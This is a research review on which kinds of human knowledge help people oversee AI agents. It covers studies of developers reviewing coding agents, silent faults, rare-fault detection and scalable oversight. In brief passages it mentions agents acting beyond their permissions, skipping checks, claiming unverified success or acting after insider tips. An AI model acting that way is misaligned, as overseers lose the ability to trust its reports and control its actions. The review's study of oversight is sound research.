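Feedback is the least tested part of the training. Vicente and Matute told participants whether they had classified practice samples correctly, but did so before the AI system appeared. Fan and colleagues' tutorial gave immediate feedback on how well people imitated a language model, not on whether they had believed a false statement from one. The French students came closest to getting such feedback when they discussed faulty answers together. Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise suggests having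 people judge a long series of real outputs, some right and some wrong, and telling them after each one whether they had accepted an error or rejected a sound answer. Feedback on both kinds of mistake would also discourage people from simply rejecting more answers.

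## Which kinds of knowledge help people supervise AI agents?

In most of the experiments on training, people judged one answer at a time. Supervising an agent involves more decisions. Suppose a gym asks a coding agent to add refunds to its billing program. Before the work starts, the overseer decides which files the agent may change and whether it may access live customer records. The agent then proposes a plan, which the overseer reads and perhaps corrects. While the agent works, the overseer decides whether to let it continue or to step in. At the end, the agent reports that refunds work and that all the tests passed, and the overseer decides whether to believe the report.

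Rejecting an agent's bad result may come too late. If the agent deleted customer records while writing code, rejecting the code won't restore them. And as Verí points out, an agent may give a correct answer after skipping a check or changing something it had no authority to change.

These decisions may draw on different kinds of knowledge. Someone who has used agents a lot may be good at setting permissions, because they have seen what agents do with too much freedom. Checking the billing code takes programming skill and an understanding of how refunds should work.

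### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all of the developers used agents several times a week. The researchers found four forms of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts the task.

In a priori control, developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. In co-planning, the developer and the agent agree on how to do the task. Developers often split a large job into small pieces that they could test separately, and some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.

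Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and interrupting it if necessary. The developers rarely did this, probably because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they did interrupt, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt. The developers talked most about post hoc review, or checking and correcting the finished work. They found it tiring because they had not written the code and had to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

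Experience with agents teaches things a programming course would not, and it seems most useful for planning and spotting trouble early. One developer said that knowing what an agent usually gets right and wrong helped in deciding how much guidance to give it. Another had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour of work, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

Reviewing an agent's work afterward depends more on knowing the field, and developers who lacked that knowledge tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is good evidence only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

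Interviews show what developers do and believe, but not which of their habits catch errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may partly reflect that company's rules and tools.

### Silent faults in Python code

Another study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), did count the errors. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function a gym might need, such as a waiting list or an attendance record.

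The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they handed in their work, but the instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

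In the billing task, the silent fault made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Charging a member and then refunding the same amount would expose this fault, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a recorded outcome, or 39%. Better programmers resolved more of them.

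| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent faults resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

People with stronger Python skills tended to be better at resolving faults (rank correlation 0.34, p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents showed no association with resolving faults (p above 0.48). People who often delegated work to agents were no better at catching an agent's mistakes than people who seldom did.

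This weakly supports the view that task expertise matters more. With 36 people, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.01 to 0.60. The beginners' figure is 2 faults out of 12, and the advanced programmers' is 8 out of 14. Each person met only two silent faults, so one lucky guess could move someone from the bottom of the ranking to the middle.

The experiment also does not establish that Python skill matters more than experience with agents. A p-value above 0.48 implies that the correlation with agent experience was no larger than about 0.12 in this sample, but the true value could be as high as 0.4. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether the two associations differed, and one can be statistically significant and the other not even when their true values are the same. They measured experience with agents rather than AI literacy, so the result is weak evidence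 about people who have studied how agents fail but seldom use them.

Participants rated their own Python skill. They may have done so more accurately than people rate their own AI literacy, because the levels on the scale described particular abilities, such as being comfortable with functions, data structures and common libraries. If their ratings were equally poor, that would be a serious weakness.

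Participants had to repair a fault to resolve it, so rejecting more code would not alone have improved their scores. However, a more suspicious person might check more code and therefore repair more faults, while also wasting time on correct code. The comparison by Python skill covers only the silent faults, so it doesn't show whether the advanced programmers were better at telling faulty code from correct code or just checked all of it more thoroughly.

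### Choosing the right check

Participants rarely accepted the agent's code without any further checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got with each silent fault.

| What happened | Silent faults (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
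| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the fault | 28 |

All but two of the 28 successes followed the same route. The participant chose a check relevant to the task (40 of 71 cases), the check exposed the fault (35 of those 40), the participant recognised it (30 of 35) and then fixed it (26 of 30). The overall success rate on this route is the product of the four:

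0.56 × 0.88 × 0.86 × 0.87 = 0.37

If everyone had chosen a relevant check and the other rates had stayed the same, participants would have resolved about 65% of the faults. Perfecting any one later step instead would have let them resolve at most 43%. The 65% estimate is optimistic, since people who don't know what to check may also struggle to interpret the result. But participants failed to resolve far more faults because they chose the wrong check than because of mistakes at any later step.

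To choose the right check, people need to know what could go wrong with the particular piece of work. Teaching them that agents make mistakes would encourage them to check, but they were already checking in 65 of the 71 cases. They still would not know to try a charge and an equal refund. Teaching them what kinds of fault coding agents tend to introduce might help more, but nobody in this experiment was taught this.

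Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the silent fault, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. More time did not guarantee success, however. In a task on merging class times, the agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the program joined classes that ran back to back. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, and only 1 of 12 resolved the fault. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where 9 of 12 resolved the fault.

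Participants were nearly as confident when they had missed a fault as when they had resolved one, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen people resolved one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People who rated themselves higher than others did not tend to check more. Asking programmers "did you check this less carefully than usual?" might therefore help them decide whether to look again, but asking job applicants how thorough they are would not help an employer choose between them.

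### Feedback and visible failures

Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. They resolved 28% of silent faults before this and 51% afterwards. They made extra checks about as often (in 92% of cases before and 91% after), but their checks were better, and they recognised the fault in 54% of cases, up from 31%.

The improvement was more than half the size of the gap between beginners and advanced programmers, which gives some support to Kahneman and Klein's argument that people need feedback to develop skill. But every participant got the feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. People who had missed a fault also learned from the feedback that the tasks contained traps, and one participant said they checked more thoroughly in the second half for that reason. People supervising agents at work seldom get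 such a clear hint.

Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

### What experience with agents changes

Experience with agents may change how much people let an agent do, even if it does not make them much better at catching errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data from Anthropic on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and people gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. They may have learned which tasks it does reliably or stopped worrying about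 it. Usage data can't distinguish these explanations without a record of whether the agent's actions were right.

Approval rates have the same problem, because they don't measure error discrimination on their own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking by reflex, although it adds that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. If 3% of requests were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 97% of all requests. Someone who refused 3% at random would have the same approval rate but would let through 97% of the harmful requests.

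### Experts who missed a circular model

Task expertise does not help an overseer who leaves the important decisions to the agent. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to do a data-science task with an agent. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The data had no record of who had left, and the instructions said so.

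On its own, the agent made up the missing information from the other data and then used the same data to predict it. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as having left, and then find that people with few meetings leave. Such a model can be over 90% accurate on these labels and still be useless for predicting who will really leave.

Fifteen participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had this fault, and none of the people who produced them noticed it. The fault was in 4 of the 6 experts' models and 7 of the 9 novices' models, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants.

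Experts understood more of what they had made than novices did. When the researchers assessed participants' understanding of the data and the model, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. These three had left most of the work to the agent, and one had passed the whole job to three further agents and run out of time before reviewing the result.

Participants who involved themselves more tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73) but finish less of the task (−0.59). The first correlation does not prove that involvement produced the understanding, because people who understand the work may find it easier to stay involved. Still, the zero scores among experts fit the human-factors argument that people can have knowledge and not use it. The deadline made this more likely, because anyone who stopped to examine the data risked handing in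 an unfinished notebook.

Some participants asked the agent to check its own work. Two novices who did this completed every part of the task, but neither discovered that their model was circular.

Participants who said beforehand that they were comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but the researchers did not grade their work any higher. On a five-point scale of human involvement, novices described themselves as about one point more involved than the researchers observed, while experts' descriptions of themselves were about right on average. Many novices were unfamiliar with the task, which may explain part of their gap.

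Ma and colleagues measured expertise with a self-rating that included how often people used AI for data science, so the study can't separate the effects of task expertise from those of AI experience. Technical knowledge may not make people more alert. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that technical experts were sometimes less likely than others to notice that an agent had been compromised.

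### Watching an agent use a computer

Agents that browse the web and fill in forms are harder to check in one way, because there may be no test to run at the end. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such an agent, each with 12 people who already knew something about agents.

One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Familiarity with agents was not enough to prevent these errors, although the study had no comparison group of people unfamiliar with agents.

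In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This reasoning can mislead people who know how an agent ought to work, because the agent may visit the right website, look for the right prices and add them up correctly, but still have guessed one of the prices.

The researchers then built an interface that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this interface and 73% with the ordinary one. Based on the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the small improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). Its green ticks may have contributed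 to this confidence, since they repeated the agent's own claims about which requirements it had met.

Overseers can also avoid harm without understanding what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could stop the agent if they disagreed with its actions.

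Participants avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They did worse on two and equally well on the other four. Avoidance of preselected settings rose from 33% to 80%. But participants were less aware of manipulation, reporting none in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected and missed the rest of the page.

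Part of the improvement came from caution, as participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They may have lowered their threshold for stopping the agent without getting better at recognising manipulation. Every task contained a manipulative design, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have stopped the agent unnecessarily. Some of the result was also due to Operator itself, which had avoided more of the designs than any other agent in an earlier test.

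### Skills without a test

Employers have little to help them choose people to supervise agents. A Python test covers part of reviewing code, but not the decisions about permissions, plans and recovery. Verí reviewed 20 instruments and found two that partly cover the control of agents. One scores how well teams of people and agents work together in a game, and the other is the US Navy training assessment, designed for one setting.

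Verí compiled a list of what a fuller test would need to cover, drawing partly on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews. The list is a proposal. Nobody has shown that the same people tend to be good at everything on it, or that those who are good at it prevent more errors. The tasks with silent faults came close to testing whether people can tell a claim of success from evidence of it, but the agent in that experiment had fixed permissions and could do no lasting damage. Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers all of these skills:

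- giving an agent only the permissions that the task requires
- recognising when new evidence means that an approved plan has to change
- keeping a working version to return to, and deciding whether to continue, narrow the task, go back, start again or refer the problem to someone else
- keeping the review of the work separate from its production, so that the same reasoning does not shape both
- preventing agents that work in parallel from interfering with each other, and planning in advance how to combine their work
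- distinguishing an agent's statement that it has finished from independent evidence that it has
- closing a task with every failed, skipped or unverified check in plain view

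## Does general knowledge help when the system is as capable as its overseer?

Most errors in the experiments so far were common, and people could recognise them with the right check. For example, a programmer who tested the gym's billing code with a charge and an equal refund would see the fault. As systems improve, fewer of their outputs are wrong, the remaining errors look more plausible, and some of the work is too hard for the overseer to do alone. An overseer who has learned only that AI makes mistakes will then distrust outputs that are nearly all sound.

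### Physicists who marked right answers wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of the 50 for under $3 each on average.

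Astra at first seemed to have done worse, because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. But when they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to all of these problems were right.

These physicists had more task expertise than most overseers will have, and many contributors had adapted problems from their own published work. Their mistakes also matter for oversight research, which usually scores people against an answer key. An experiment using the original key would have counted someone who accepted Astra's correct answers as over-reliant on AI.

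Suppose an AI system gets 2% of problems wrong, an expert gets 6% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 8% of problems, and the AI will be right in about three-quarters of those disagreements. An expert who rejects the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own will usually reject a right answer. The disagreements are still useful, because they include every AI error that the expert doesn't also make. The expert should respond to them by rechecking both answers, but few employers will pay for a day of an expert's time to check an answer that cost $3.

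The weaker agents made some errors that an expert would have noticed easily. On one four-dimensional problem, two of them used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. For one problem, it took its starting data from a relevant published paper instead of using the data the problem specified. Someone who had learned that AI invents references would have looked up the paper and found that it was real. To catch the error, they would have had to compare the data Claude used with the data in the problem.

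### Rare faults and false alarms

When faults are rare enough, even a good overseer rejects more sound outputs than faulty ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs when an overseer catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.5.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Faults caught | Sound outputs wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
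|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 36% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 98% |

The overseer is equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones in every row. If a share p of outputs is faulty, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

share of rejections that are correct = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Colleagues who have to redo the rejected work will soon notice that most of it was fine. The overseer may respond by raising their threshold for rejecting work until half of their rejections are correct. At a fault rate of 1%, they would then catch only about 45% of the faults.

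General suspicion is also less worthwhile when faults are rare. In the earlier invented example, the more AI-literate programmers rejected 10 percentage points more of the bad suggestions and 5 points more of the good ones. When 10% of suggestions were bad, this was worthwhile if missing a bad one did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. When 1% are bad, that threshold rises to about 50 times. Short AI lessons that mainly make people reject more outputs could therefore do more harm than good with a very reliable system, unless a missed fault is disastrous.

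### People miss what they seldom see

The table assumes that the overseer still catches 80% of the faults, but people tend to catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

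*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change significantly. The shift in how much evidence people needed was larger in smaller studies, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

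Task expertise does not seem to prevent this. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners). *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013) reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting, where cancer was rare. Six radiologists missed 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half had cancer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used millions of trials from a baggage-screening phone game, reports very poor detection of the rarest items.

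Rapid feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill, can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift in the threshold. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that there was no target.

One solution is to give people feedback on a set of cases with more faults than they meet at work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried this on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer of them when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Part of this improvement may simply reflect a lower threshold for labeling a cell cancerous. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*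 describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. Using the majority vote of seven students increased the share missed, because a majority tends to be wrong when most of its members are. Before each block of images, the students knew what proportion of the cells were cancerous. Telling overseers how often a system fails may therefore not stop them from missing its failures, and someone who learns that 99% of outputs are sound has good reason to expect the next one to be sound.

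Lapses of attention may also be involved. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, which fits the view that working conditions matter more than knowledge. All of this research used images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone reading an AI-written report.

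### Non-experts supervising a stronger model

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the task. Its methods are hard to test because if nobody can judge a system's answers, nobody can tell whether an overseer judged them correctly.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without help from the experts, and the experts then assess how well the ordinary people did. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would check the advice.

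*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, which used answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered 100 specialised exam questions, or 100 questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. With a chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

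The results came from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten, but excluded one person from each task who did far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions). The design required excluding these two because it needed non-experts, but they were probably also the best able to judge the chatbot's answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the success. Participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly when they had a longer conversation with the chatbot. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. A person who knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and copies a model that is right 70% of the time on the others, gets 79 right. That is 9 more than the model would get alone, but the person has not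 caught any errors by examining the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same method adds only 1.5 right answers on average.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading them helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A literacy course that tells students to "check other sources" may therefore not be enough if students mostly look for confirmation.

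Researchers are trying to divide hard judgments into parts that people can handle. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks beyond any single expert, where specialists only need to rule out wrong answers within their own fields. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most such methods assume one person can judge each part correctly, even though experts may disagree about some parts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production as of October 2026.

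### Experts and non-experts as judges

Several recent papers favour experts as judges, though their evidence is mostly indirect. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably judge an AI system's health advice or its analysis of a geopolitical crisis. It also reports that a leading AI model agreed with experts far less often when researchers had not adjusted it to match the experts' judgments. Agreement with experts is a sensible standard for health advice, but the physics problems show that it can penalise a judge who is right when the experts are wrong.

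*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which an expert working with a team of AI agents caught between 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents under the lead agent. The expert often caught problems that required scientific judgment or looking at charts of the results. The agents caught many of the other errors themselves, so an expert who only rechecked their routine work might have added less.

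Neither paper compares experts and non-experts checking the same outputs from a system more capable than either group. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' Python experiment, in which better programmers resolved more silent faults but people with more experience of AI agents did not. The experiment used short programs that a good programmer could have written alone, so its results may not hold for harder work.

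### Fewer corrections with AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of people judging AI-safety tasks. It shows what an overseer can lose by working with AI, although it did not measure knowledge of AI. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors from Stanford University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a chatbot was being deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction.

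Three people answered each question in each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of questions, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. In another condition, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short argument for each. The groups' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

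| Per 100 questions | Without AI help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (34.7 questions) | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Right where Sonnet was right (65.3 questions) | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Total right | 62.5 | 61.7 |

With help, the groups corrected nearly 6 fewer of Sonnet's errors per 100 questions, but they agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, so their total accuracy barely fell. The help still made their oversight much worse, because the gains came on questions Sonnet could already answer correctly without them.

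The pattern was similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also found that assistance raised accuracy mainly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than overriding the AI's errors.

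On questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. All three people without help correctly said that the report was not deceptive, while all three with help said that it was, although they were less confident on average. Those with help may have had doubts but deferred to Sonnet anyway.

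The 36.7% figure is an imperfect measure of how often people catch errors, because people without help had not seen Sonnet's answer and so could not have been misled by its mistake. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned participants at random, so some of the difference in results may come from the participants rather than the conditions. They chose tasks on which AI models were right less than 70% of the time, and the results may differ on tasks where AI errors are rare.

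Shi and colleagues did not measure participants' AI literacy or experience, so their study can't show whether people who knew more about AI corrected more errors. They recruited everyone from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks online. Most participants therefore probably had some familiarity with AI, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether this helped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also lists a more basic open question in its research agenda: whether questioning a stronger model helps people tell if its answers are accurate.

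AI help can also reduce people's errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt-collection filings met legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant evidence, they worked faster and made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and nearly 50% fewer on two others. A citation to a filing is easier to check than a plausible argument that a chatbot is being deceptive. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its conclusion.

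### Whether knowledge of AI's failures lasts

Knowing where to look should be more valuable when faults are rare. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Most began by regrading every test. After thinking about it, they preferred to check tests with no marks, full marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse.

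Some failures do occur in more than one model. In one of Shi and colleagues' question sets, people marked each of four statements about a culture as true or false. The table covers questions that only the group or only the model answered correctly.

| Model's answer | Group right, Sonnet wrong | Sonnet right, group wrong | Group right, Gemini wrong | Gemini right, group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
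| Several statements true | 96 | 23 | 187 | 37 |
| Exactly one statement true | 20 | 133 | 12 | 117 |

Someone who had learned from Sonnet to distrust answers with several true statements could have applied the same rule to Gemini, although a different company makes it. Such knowledge can improve d′, but it is very specific. About 93% of these questions had exactly one true statement, and the rule would probably be useless for a quiz with a different mix.

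Broader rules did less well. The researchers used the earlier study's results to write rules about which questions people answer better than AI. For example, people should be better at spotting emotional manipulation, and AI should be better at checking long records of an agent's technical work. An AI model then used these rules to choose between the human and AI answers to each question in the new study. On average, this was no more accurate than always taking the AI's answer. It improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points on questions about deception but lowered it by about 7 points on the cultural questions. The model sometimes applied the rules inconsistently, so a trained person might have done better, but the result suggests that lessons from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

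Knowledge of failures also goes out of date because developers try to fix known failures. Suppose a system writes 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and 80 of the false ones are among 300 references and exact figures. An overseer with time to check 200 statements finds about 53 errors on average by choosing them all from the references and figures, compared with 20 by choosing at random. The developer then removes 95% of the errors in references and figures and half of the others, leaving 4 errors in references and figures and 10 elsewhere. The overseer's 200 checks now find an average of 2.7 errors among references and figures, or 2.8 at random, so knowing where errors used to be concentrated no longer helps.

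The physics results suggest that this is happening to the common advice not to trust language models on obscure technical details unless they look them up. Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the 50 problems without searching the web, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the research literature. An overseer who followed the advice would have spent time checking formulas that were nearly always right, and might have overlooked the starting data that Opus took from the wrong source when it had web access.

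Knowledge of what counts as evidence should last longer than knowledge of which mistakes a model makes. For example, agreement between two AI models is weaker confirmation than it seems. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's correctness on a question correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's, but at only about 0.41 with that of the group of people. People were therefore a more independent check than a second model, though they were slightly less accurate. A model's consistency can also mislead. On 39 questions about dangerous household tasks that the group got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. An overseer who knows this will not treat a repeated answer as proof, but they still need to know enough about the task to find the error.

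Overseers also take longer to replace outdated knowledge when faults are rare. An overseer who catches 80% of faults has to check about 375 outputs to collect 30 examples of a system's current errors if 10% of outputs are faulty, and about 3,750 if 1% are. Checking 3,750 outputs at three minutes each takes nearly 190 hours, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

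## What study would settle the question?

A study could settle much of the argument if it measured AI literacy, AI expertise, AI experience and task expertise in the same people, then counted both the faults they caught and the correct outputs they rejected. No experiment so far has done all of this. The Python experiment used both faulty and correct code, but each of its 36 participants encountered only two silent faults, and none took an AI literacy test. The study would have to be larger and longer than most studies in this field.

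### A test that all three views could accept

Suppose a software company lets researchers study a few hundred programmers who review an agent's code. Before the review, the programmers take an objective test of AI literacy, rate their own AI literacy, and take a technical exam on building and training AI systems. The company's records show how much each programmer has used AI tools. To measure task expertise, the researchers have the programmers write and debug code without AI, on different problems from the ones they will review. Otherwise, a programmer who happened to know one problem well would score highly on both the expertise test and the review.

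Everyone then reviews the same batch of the agent's work, which mixes many planted faults with sound outputs. Faults differ so much in difficulty that giving people different batches would distort the comparison. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 75% of the silent faults in one task and 8% in another, so someone given the easier task would have looked like a better overseer.

The study should also be able to show that each view is wrong. To test the argument from failure modes, the researchers should include some faults typical of AI, such as an invented setting for a real software library, and some that people make just as often. They should add a third set that only someone who knows how refunds or payroll work could spot, because task expertise should have the advantage there. To test the importance of working conditions, they could give a random half of the programmers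 a tight deadline and record which files each person opens and which tests they run. If d′ fell sharply under the deadline for both high and low scorers, the company would gain more by giving reviewers time than by testing them.

### Why small studies mislead

A study can miss a real relationship because its measurements are noisy. Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people, from 0 (pure chance) to 1. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

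observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The reliability of an oversight score depends on how many faults go into it. Catching one particular fault is partly luck, but luck tends to even out over many faults. If a single fault has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a score from k similar faults:

reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

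Suppose the true correlation between AI literacy and skill at catching faults is 0.40. Suppose also that the literacy test has a reliability of 0.71, like the 12-question AICOS-S, and that a score based on a single fault has a reliability of 0.15. With two faults per person, the oversight score has a reliability of 0.30 ÷ 1.15, or 0.26. The expected correlation between the two scores is then 0.40 × √(0.71 × 0.26), or about 0.17. The last column of the table gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power).

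| Seeded faults per person | Reliability of oversight score | Expected correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 263 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 146 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 106 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 87 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 77 |

The 0.15 figure is an assumption, but the Python experiment suggests it is not too pessimistic. The published results imply that 35 participants finished both silent-fault tasks and that 6 of them resolved both faults. If success on one fault had been unrelated to success on the other, about 5 would have resolved both. The correlation between the two is about 0.11, although with so few people the true value could easily be zero or 0.4.

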